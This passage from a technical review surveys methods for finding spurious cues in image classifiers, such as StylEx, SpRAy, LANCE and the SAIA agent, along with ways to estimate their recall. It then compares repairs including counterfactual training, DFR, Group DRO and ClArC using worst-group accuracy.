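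Such explanations are still guesses, and the panel sometimes had to explain a result that was the opposite of what it expected. One model predicted the race recorded for a patient from a chest X-ray, and a higher collarbone lowered its estimate that the patient was Black. The panel linked high collarbones to bedside X-rays, which it expected to be more common among Black patients because they are hospitalised more often. By that reasoning, a higher collarbone should have raised the estimate, so the panel suggested that the dataset had an unusual mix of patients. This may be right, but an explanation that can be adjusted to fit either result needs a separate test, and Lang and colleagues call for further investigation.

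In other cases, the specialists could see a change in the animation but couldn't describe it clearly or explain why it mattered. This limits diagnosis, because a developer can't collect images to correct for a cue that no expert can identify.

The procedure also excluded some cues before the panel met. Lang and colleagues analysed only classifiers that performed well, scoring about 0.8 or more on a measure of how reliably they rank positive cases above negative ones. They also removed attributes that pushed the prediction in opposite directions in different images. This removes unrealistic edits, but it could also remove a cue that raises the prediction for men and lowers it for women.

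StylEx works well on X-rays and eye photographs because clinics take these images in a standard way. Lang and colleagues warn that it can work poorly on photographs of skin conditions, where backgrounds, camera angles and lighting vary widely. This limitation matters because varied backgrounds give a classifier more chances to learn something irrelevant.

### Finding failures without a latent direction

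Some methods look for groups among a model's mistakes on existing photographs. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) groups errors in an embedding space that images share with text, like CLIP's, so a nearby phrase can describe each group. SpRAy (Spectral Relevance Analysis; Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2019) instead groups heat maps that show which parts of each image affected the prediction. The work that introduced SpRAy also reported the horse classifier's reliance on a copyright tag. Real photographs avoid the problems with generators, but they must include cases that expose the fault. If a test set of 1,000 images has the same proportions as the smile data, only about ten images break the rule, five unsmiling men and five smiling women, and a grouping method would have to find a pattern in those few. Delzer and Bender found that SpRAy works poorly when one group is very rare,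 as in this example, or when the features are complex.

LANCE (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) creates the missing images from language. A fine-tuned language model edits a text prompt, for example changing a dog on grass to a dog on snow, and an image generator produces the altered scene. If the classifier then fails, the changed words provide a name for the failure, so there is no need to match an unexplained direction to a list of attributes. However, the method depends on the language model generating the right change, and it is more likely to generate snow than a faint scanner pattern with no common name. The image generator may also change the dog along with the ground, so the name needs the same checks as one from UMO.

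DiG-IN (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2024) keeps the gradient search but runs it inside Stable Diffusion, adjusting the generator's inputs so that the image has a chosen effect on the classifier. Because Stable Diffusion is a general text-to-image model, an auditor can examine many kinds of object without training a generator for each one. But the gradients have to pass back through the denoising steps, and a person still has to interpret the images. A general model may also draw specialised images poorly, since even a StyleGAN trained on retinal photographs left out the signs of disease.

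### Agents that test their own guesses

A fourth approach has an agent run the whole investigation. The agent is a language model that can run experiments and use the results to choose the next one. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent called SAIA. The user gives it a model and a concept, such as "vase". SAIA can find the highest-scoring images in a fixed dataset, generate new images, edit existing ones and read the model's score for each. It does not need the model's gradients.

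SAIA tests each conclusion it reaches, such as "the model prefers vases with flowers". A separate copy of the language model writes two sets of prompts, one for vases with flowers and one for vases without, and a text-to-image model generates images from them. If the average scores of the two sets are too close, SAIA examines the exceptions and starts another round of experiments. Two to four rounds are usually enough, and it stops after ten at most. In one example, SAIA first concluded that a model recognised teddy bears in educational settings, but the test images showed that the scores depended more on whether a child was playing with the bear.

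The test bed is unusually large for this field. Li and colleagues built 130 models with known reliances of 18 types, including colour, material, background and the age or gender of a person in the picture. Each one combines an object detector $O$ with an attribute detector $A$ that returns 1 if the attribute is present and 0 if it is not. When the object is present, the score is in effect

$$C(x) = O(x)\,\left[1 - \alpha\,(1 - A(x))\right]$$

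where a larger $\alpha$ means a stronger reliance. If the object detector gives a bird 0.8 and $\alpha$ is 0.9, the bird scores 0.8 on a beach and 0.08 anywhere else. With an $\alpha$ of 0.5, it scores 0.4 away from the beach.

SAIA's descriptions predicted the models' scores better than those of three simpler methods, including MAIA, an agent with the same tools that doesn't test its conclusions. However, when a language model compared the descriptions with the true answer, it preferred SAIA's only 59 to 62 per cent of the time for the strong reliances, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. SAIA also did worse when the planted link contradicted common associations, for instance when an apron detector responded more strongly to men. Li and colleagues think the likely reason is the expectations of the language model that SAIA uses. This matters for audits because the cues that people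 overlook may also be ones that a language model rates as unlikely.

Ten further models each rely on two attributes, so testing on them comes closest to measuring what a method misses. Five respond fully only if both attributes are present, as in a wooden bench on a beach. SAIA identified both attributes in four of these. The other five respond fully to either attribute, and SAIA identified both in only one of them. MAIA did not find both attributes in any of the ten.

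Li and colleagues suggest that SAIA stops once it has found one attribute. Its test can allow this when either attribute alone is enough for a high score. Suppose SAIA has found the wood but not the beach, and tests its conclusion on ten wooden benches and ten others, with one bench in each set on a beach. If the model needs both attributes, only one wooden bench scores high, so the conclusion is correct for 11 of the 20 images and SAIA keeps searching. If either attribute is enough, all ten wooden benches score high and nine of the others score low. The conclusion is then correct for 19 of the 20 images, so SAIA stops without finding the beach.

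Five models of each kind are too few for a firm comparison. If SAIA were equally good at both kinds, it would still do at least this much better on the first kind by chance about one time in ten. SAIA ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is old by 2026 standards, so a newer language model might do better. But a more capable model would face the same problem if its test accepted an incomplete description.

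Li and colleagues also applied SAIA to two widely used models. According to SAIA's analysis, CLIP relies partly on classrooms to recognise teachers and on traditional laboratories to recognise scientists, while YOLOv8, an object detector trained for driving, detects pedestrians more readily at crossings. Li and colleagues leave practitioners to decide which of these dependencies are harmful. Relying on classrooms may be reasonable when someone searches a photo library for teachers, but it is dangerous for a driving system to detect pedestrians less readily away from crossings.

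The 130 models would make a good common benchmark for latent searches, but Li and colleagues did not test any such searches on them. Black-box searches could use the models unchanged. UMO would be at a disadvantage because an attribute detector that switches between 0 and 1 has no useful gradient, so the benchmark would need a version in which the score changes smoothly. The benchmark also defines most of its attributes by text descriptions, so it can't measure how well any method finds a cue that is hard to put into words.

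### Unexpected cues and missed ones

The best argument for automatic search is that it can find cues like eyeliner. A team planning a test set for a haemoglobin classifier would probably record age, sex, skin tone and camera type. Few teams would label make-up, and fewer would measure the ring around the cornea. Finding such a cue once is enough to make the search useful, even if it misses others, because people can then test the cue with ordinary photographs.

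It is less certain how often the search finds correlations that people would not have guessed. Li and Xu write that their object and scene attributes could be hard to guess in advance, but their ten volunteers named the changes after seeing the images. In a fair test, specialists would list the correlations they suspected before seeing any results, and researchers would then count how many confirmed discoveries were missing from the lists. Some discoveries might be less surprising than they look, since an experienced radiologist, for example, could well have suspected exposure.

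To support a claim that a model is safe, an auditor needs to estimate recall, the share of the model's spurious cues that the method finds. A list of five cues doesn't show whether the model relies on five or fifty. An empty list is even harder to interpret, because the generator might be unable to draw a cue, the search might have stopped at a weaker direction, or the cue might have no name.

Recall depends on every stage of the method. If $g$ is the share of cues that the generator can vary, $s$ the share of those that the search finds, and $n$ the share of those that receive the right name, then

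$$R = g \cdot s \cdot n$$

Even if the three shares were 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7, recall, which is their product, would be only 0.44. A developer who measured each share separately would know which part to improve. For the ordinary StyleGAN on retinal photographs, the first share was apparently close to zero, so improving the search or the names could not have helped.

Planting known biases is the obvious way to estimate recall, but a precise estimate takes many of them. If the true recall were 50 per cent, about 96 independent cues would give a margin of ten percentage points either way. UMO's planted-bias test has three cues, and a method with a recall of 37 per cent would find all three about one time in twenty. The cues should range from weak to strong and include backgrounds and image-wide properties as well as parts of objects. The test also needs models with no planted cue, to count false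 alarms, and a fixed limit on how many candidates a method may name, since without one a method could reach perfect recall by naming every candidate on its list.

A deeper problem with planting cues is that somebody has to think of them. High recall on smiles, lipstick and beaches may be a poor guide to recall on cues that nobody has imagined. Testers could reduce this problem by choosing cues without naming them. For example, they could pick a random direction in the vector space of an image encoder that the search doesn't use, then select training images so that this direction correlates with the label. The test should include cues with no obvious name, and this method would produce some.

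Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many animals live in a forest without seeing them all. They catch some, mark and release them, and later count the marked animals in a second catch. If two searches find $n_1$ and $n_2$ cues and share $m$ of them, the same reasoning estimates the total as

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

With 12 cues from one search, 10 from the other and 6 in common, the estimated total is 20. The searches have found 16 of them, so about 4 remain.

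The formula works only if a cue found by one search is no more likely to be found by the other. It would fail on Wang and colleagues' cat-or-dog diagnosis, where the two generators gave the same six leading attributes. The estimated total would be six, which implies that no cues were missed. But the comparison covered only the top six, and neither diagnosis could include a cue missing from the shared list of candidate names, however strongly the classifier relied on it. A latent search and a method that groups errors on real photographs would make a better pair, because they share fewer weaknesses.

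Instead of counting cues, an auditor can also estimate how many of the model's errors the discovered cues explain. Suppose the auditor draws 500 photographs at random from the place where the model will work, and people label the true class of each. The model gets 60 wrong. The auditor then edits or retakes those 60 pictures so that the discovered cues no longer mislead the model, and 24 of the errors disappear. The discovered cues account for at most 40 per cent of the errors, since some of the 24 might have disappeared after any edit of that size. The other 36 may come from undiscovered cues, or from blurred and ambiguous pictures.

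This estimate needs human labels, so it's impossible to tell how much a diagnosis missed without some kind of test set. But the labels cover only the classes, so nobody has to guess in advance that eyeliner, the number of beds or the road surface should be recorded.

| Method | Access to the model | Images and generators | Human input | Failures it can find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation search | Gradients | A generator for the subject | Labels for any attributes to exclude, and people to name the change | One change per run that people can recognise |
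| UMO | Gradients | Ready-made generators | Class names, a request for attribute names, loss weights and the number of edit vectors | Changes that CLIP can match with a listed name |
| StylEx with a panel | Gradients, to train the generator | The classifier's training images | Specialists who know the subject and the data | Fine details in standardised images, including signs that experts don't expect |
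| Domino | Predictions | Labelled photographs that include the model's errors | Class labels and a check of each group | Errors that share visible features |
| SpRAy | Internal activations | Existing photographs | Inspection of each group of heat maps | Cues in a particular place that many images share |
| LANCE | Predictions | A text-to-image generator | A check that the edit changed only what the words describe | Changes that a language model can suggest |
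| DiG-IN | Gradients | Stable Diffusion | A prompt, and people to interpret the images | Visible changes within the range of a general generator |
| SAIA | Scores | A fixed image set, a text-to-image generator and an image editor | The concept to examine, and a decision about which cues are harmful | Attributes that a language model can suggest and describe, often only one of several |

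## Using the edited images to repair the model

If an edit changes a classifier's prediction but not the true class, the classifier is wrong about the edited image, and a developer can train on that image. For example, if removing a smile makes a gender classifier label a man "female", the developer can add the edited picture to the training data with the label "male". Enough such pictures weaken the classifier's association between smiling and "male", and the developer doesn't have to find more photographs of unsmiling men.

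### Counterfactual training

Luo and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both repair classifiers in this way and call the procedure counterfactual training. It starts with a trained model and repeats five steps:

1. Search the generator's latent space for edits that flip the model's current predictions.
2. Generate a set of edited images, and give each one the label of the image before the edit.
3. Mix them with ordinary training images. Wang and colleagues use equal numbers of each.
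4. Update the model's weights on this mixture.
5. Search again, because the updated model may resist the old edits but not new ones.

Luo and colleagues write the goal as

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_x\left[L_{CE}\left(f_\theta(\hat{x}),\, f_\theta(x)\right)\right]$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the edit of image $x$ that the search finds against the current weights $\theta$. The search pushes the two predictions apart, and training pulls them back together. ZOOM's training can't repair a weakness outside the user's list of attributes, whereas UMO's search can find different attributes in each round.

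### Why the label must survive the edit

Suppose the search turns the man into a woman, and the classifier correctly assigns the new image a 0.9 probability of being female. The loss is 2.30 with the old label, "male", but would be 0.11 with the correct label. Training on the old label therefore pushes the classifier towards a mistake, and the push is strongest when the classifier is most confident of the right answer. UMO relies on its CLIP term to prevent such edits, so if that term fails, both the diagnosis and the repair suffer.

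In the user study by Luo and colleagues, up to 12 per cent of answers disagreed that the edit had kept the true class. A batch with equal numbers of edited and ordinary images could therefore have up to 6 per cent of its labels wrong. That might not ruin the training, but these errors all teach the model to ignore features that define the class.

The original label can also be wrong before any edit. Sampled images have no labels, so Luo and colleagues use the model's own prediction on the unedited image. Wang and colleagues don't state which label they use. Relying on the model's prediction is risky if the model has a strong bias. Imagine a gender classifier that looks only at the smile, a generator that draws all four kinds of face equally often, and an edit that always reverses the smile:

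| Generated face | Prediction, which becomes the label | Edited face | Label correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling man | Male | Unsmiling man | Yes |
| Unsmiling man | Female | Smiling man | No |
| Smiling woman | Male | Unsmiling woman | No |
| Unsmiling woman | Female | Smiling woman | Yes |

Half the edited images have wrong labels, and all of them follow the rule "smiling means female". Of the original photographs, 99 per cent follow the opposite rule. In an equal mixture of the two, the photographs' smile rule would predict only 49.5 per cent of the labels, while the person's gender would predict 75 per cent, so training would still favour gender over the smile. But a model that can tell generated images from photographs could fit 99.5 per cent of the labels by using a different smile rule for each, and it would then keep its bias on real photographs. With correct labels, gender alone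 would fit every image.

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) starts from labelled photographs and has a teacher, either a person or a trusted model, check the edits. If the teacher decides that the true class is unchanged, the procedure adds the edited image to the training data with its original label. Otherwise it discards the image. Delzer and Bender made four edits for each of 1,000 images. At five seconds per edit, a human teacher would have needed about five and a half hours to check all 4,000. They used a second classifier as the teacher instead.

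*Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* proposes reducing this work by having the teacher judge each direction in DiDAE's dictionary once and applying that judgement to every image and target model. With 10 directions, 5 models and 100 edits per direction per model, the teacher makes 10 decisions instead of 5,000. However, if a direction changes the class in some images and not in others, a single judgement will mislabel some of the edited images.

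### Flip resistance

Wang and colleagues measure the repair by flip resistance, the share of images whose predicted class the search fails to flip. It is 100 per cent minus the flip rate. They ran UMO's search for 25 and for 100 steps against three versions of a perceived-age classifier:

| Measure, % | Base model | After ZOOM training | After UMO training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the CelebA test set | 86.70 | 87.31 | 86.23 |
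| Flip resistance, 25 steps | 0.78 | 8.59 | 98.44 |
| Flip resistance, 100 steps | 0.00 | 0.00 | 96.09 |

For a big-lips classifier, UMO training raised flip resistance after 100 steps from 0 to 97.66 per cent, while ZOOM training left it at 0. All three versions of the classifier had an accuracy of about 70 per cent. Every flip resistance in these results is a multiple of 1/128, so the test probably used only 128 images, which is still enough to establish differences of this size.

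The results are less impressive as evidence of a general repair, because Wang and colleagues tested the UMO-trained model with the same search they had trained it against. When Luo and colleagues tested an age classifier with ZOOM's search on 10,000 images, ZOOM training raised its flip resistance after 100 steps from 9.04 to 95.65 per cent. But when Wang and colleagues ran UMO's search against a ZOOM-trained age classifier, the search flipped every prediction. The two papers trained their models separately, but resistance to one search evidently may not carry over to another. A UMO-trained model might do just as badly against a third search, and Wang and colleagues report no such test.

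A classifier can also have high flip resistance without relying on the right features. One that labels every face "young" has a flip resistance of 100 per cent and would be right about roughly 77 per cent of CelebA faces. The accuracy of 86.23 per cent rules out this extreme case, but it doesn't rule out a remaining spurious correlation, since the test set contains many of the same correlations as the training set.

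Wang and colleagues could have run a better test by retraining a model they already had, the gender classifier with the planted smile bias, and counting its errors on real photographs of unsmiling men and smiling women. They report no accuracy for such groups, and they don't say that either classifier they did retrain had a planted bias.

### Accuracy in the worst group

To measure a repair directly, a tester divides the images into groups by class and cue. For the smile bias, the groups are smiling men, unsmiling men, smiling women and unsmiling women. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any group:

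$$\mathrm{WGA} = \min_g \frac{\text{correct predictions in group } g}{\text{images in group } g}$$

A classifier that relies only on the smile would correctly classify 99 per cent of images drawn in the training proportions, but its worst-group accuracy would be zero. Delzer and Bender found a similar failure in practice, using pictures of small squares in which background brightness correlated with the class. Their uncorrected model scored 97.5 per cent on the validation set but 1.8 per cent on the worst group of the test set.

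The main measure was average group accuracy, the unweighted mean of the accuracies for each group. It stops the large groups from dominating, but it can hide a drop in accuracy for one group. One repair of a hair-colour classifier raised the average from 72.7 to 73.1 per cent while accuracy for the worst group fell from 38.2 to 35.8 per cent.

Worst-group accuracy requires labels for the cue and is noisy when the rarest group is small. It also covers only the cue that defines the groups. When Delzer and Bender examined their hair-colour classifier, whose planted cue was gender, its heat maps often grouped by background colour instead. A good score across the gender groups would not show whether the classifier also relied on background colour.

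### Four alternatives to edited images

Delzer and Bender compared CFKD with four other repairs. Two of them change how much each group counts. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) takes the same number of images from every group and retrains only the model's last layer on them. Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, updates the whole model to reduce the loss in the worst group:

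$$\min_\theta \max_g\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in g}\left[L\left(f_\theta(x), y\right)\right]$$

In practice, it trains on all groups at each step but gives more weight to those with higher losses.

The other two methods, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, work on a direction in the target model's own features, the numbers that one of its inner layers computes. No generator is involved. They compare images with and without the cue, within one class, to find the cue's direction $v$. P-ClArC then replaces each feature vector $a$ with

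$$a' = a - v\,v^\top (a - z)$$

where $v$ has length 1 and $z$ is the average for images without the cue. Suppose an image scores 2 for the object's shape and 3 for the cue, and the average image without the cue scores 2 and 0.5. If $v$ points exactly along the cue, the new scores are 2 and 0.5, as intended. If $v$ is (0.6, 0.8), they are 0.8 and 1.4, so the model loses much of the shape and keeps part of the cue. RR-ClArC leaves the features in place and adds a training penalty for changes in the output along $v$.

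### What the 2026 comparison found

Delzer and Bender made the task hard on purpose. Apart from Follicles, a medical set of 1,507 images, each dataset had 800 training images and 200 validation images. The smallest groups had eight training images and two validation images. In the two-sided versions, 98 per cent of the images in each class shared one value of the cue, and that value differed between the classes. In the one-sided versions, only one class was skewed this way, and the other had both values equally often.

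The cues were background brightness for the squares, watermark opacity for smiling, gender for blond hair, the hospital's colour tint for cancer in tissue, and size for ovarian follicle maturity. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. Every method had the true group labels except CFKD, which doesn't use them.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
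| Squares, two-sided | 1.8 | 88.3 | 53.6 | 37.3 | 50.3 | 4.8 |
| Squares, one-sided | 12.0 | 78.0 | 81.0 | 63.0 | 58.8 | 50.0 |
| Smiling, two-sided | 7.3 | 51.2 | 32.6 | 27.6 | 4.8 | 34.1 |
| Smiling, one-sided | 1.0 | 84.4 | 65.4 | 14.3 | 42.7 | 1.5 |
| Blond hair, two-sided | 38.2 | 52.1 | 55.8 | 38.8 | 39.4 | 35.8 |
| Blond hair, one-sided | 40.6 | 67.9 | 66.1 | 55.8 | 43.0 | 41.8 |
| Tissue, two-sided | 9.2 | 45.9 | 68.7 | 62.6 | 53.9 | 23.0 |
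| Tissue, one-sided | 42.1 | 36.2 | 54.9 | 65.3 | 75.6 | 60.5 |
| Follicles | 48.1 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 70.8 |

CFKD had the highest average group accuracy in six of the nine settings, but the highest worst-group accuracy in only four. RR-ClArC was highest on that second measure in three, and the means over all nine settings are close, at 63 per cent for CFKD and 61 for RR-ClArC. Some of the leads also depend on only a few images. The rare group in the blond-hair test has 165 images, so RR-ClArC's lead in the two-sided version amounts to six images. The Follicles test set has only about 150 images, and DFR's lead there may come from a single one.

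CFKD reduced worst-group performance on one-sided tissue. This may be because SCE, which made CFKD's edits, tends to change the tissue's class and the hospital's tint together, as it did in the October benchmark of DiDAE. The teacher would then have few usable edits to keep.

The comparison favours CFKD over DFR in two ways. First, CFKD's teacher was trained on balanced data, which a developer with a biased dataset would not have, although an expert could replace the teacher. Second, DFR normally uses images held back from the original training, but here it had to reuse 32 training images, eight per group. The model had usually memorised these already, so their loss was close to zero and DFR could learn almost nothing from them. DFR had more to learn from on Follicles, where it had 93 images per group and the model had got nearly a fifth of them wrong. Bender also led the work that introduced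 CFKD, so an independent group should repeat the comparison.

True group labels are rarely available in practice. When Delzer and Bender used SpRAy to estimate them, the labels were good enough to use in only five of the nine settings. Even in those five, the results were unstable. On the two-sided squares, RR-ClArC's worst-group accuracy rose from 53.6 per cent with the true labels to 75.2 per cent with SpRAy's, although the two sets of labels were almost identical. Delzer and Bender attribute such swings mostly to the validation set, where the accuracy of a group with two images can only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent.

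*Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* replaces SCE with DiDAE in CFKD, using the January version of its editing step. Average group accuracy rose from 51.1 to 91.9 per cent on the two-sided squares and reached 78.3 per cent on blond hair. The paper gives the starting accuracy for blond hair as 74.3 per cent, but its measure of improvement implies 72.7, which is also Delzer and Bender's figure. CFKD with SCE did slightly better on both, at 94.5 and 79.1 per cent, so DiDAE's advantage is speed. These results add little independent support, because Bender is an author of both papers and most of the figures for the competing methods are identical. The DiDAE paper also gives no worst-group accuracy, which could be as low as 13 per cent when the average over four groups is 78.3.

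A second experiment in the DiDAE paper compares CFKD directly with removing a direction. The target models were simple linear classifiers that used the features of a frozen foundation model:

| Average group accuracy, % | Squares | Blond hair |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 73.4 | 55.0 |
| Direction removed | 87.6 | 66.8 |
| CFKD | 92.4 | 72.3 |

Bender and Morik think foundation models encode the same information in several directions, so removing one direction leaves copies of the cue in others. Editing the image changes all the copies at once.

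### Which repair to use

If the cue has labels and every group has a hundred or more images, DFR is a sensible first choice because it is quick, needs no generator and has almost no settings to tune. It can fail when the earlier layers have already mixed the cue with the correct feature. Group DRO can change those layers too, but it needs group labels for all the training images. It also needs strong regularisation, since a large network can memorise the rare images and bring their loss to zero while still relying on the cue.

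Removing a direction suits a simple cue, such as a tint, that the model encodes separately from the class. P-ClArC takes little compute and sometimes needs no retraining. But it removes the direction for every class, which is a mistake if snow is misleading for wolves and useful for ski resorts. RR-ClArC can limit its penalty to chosen classes, so it is the safer choice for a model with many classes. Both methods need an accurate direction, which is hard to estimate from eight images.

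Counterfactual training is most useful when a group is nearly or completely empty. If every man in the training data smiles and no woman does, DFR and Group DRO have no unsmiling men to learn from, and the ClArC methods have no class that contains both smiling and unsmiling faces. CFKD can create the missing images if the generator is able to produce them. It can also address several unlabelled cues in one run. Its drawbacks are the computation, the teacher's time and the number of class changes to cover. A classifier of 200 bird species has 39,800 ordered pairs of classes, so a developer would have to choose the pairs that matter.

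With any of these methods, the repaired model still needs to be tested on real photographs of the rare group that were not used for training or model selection.
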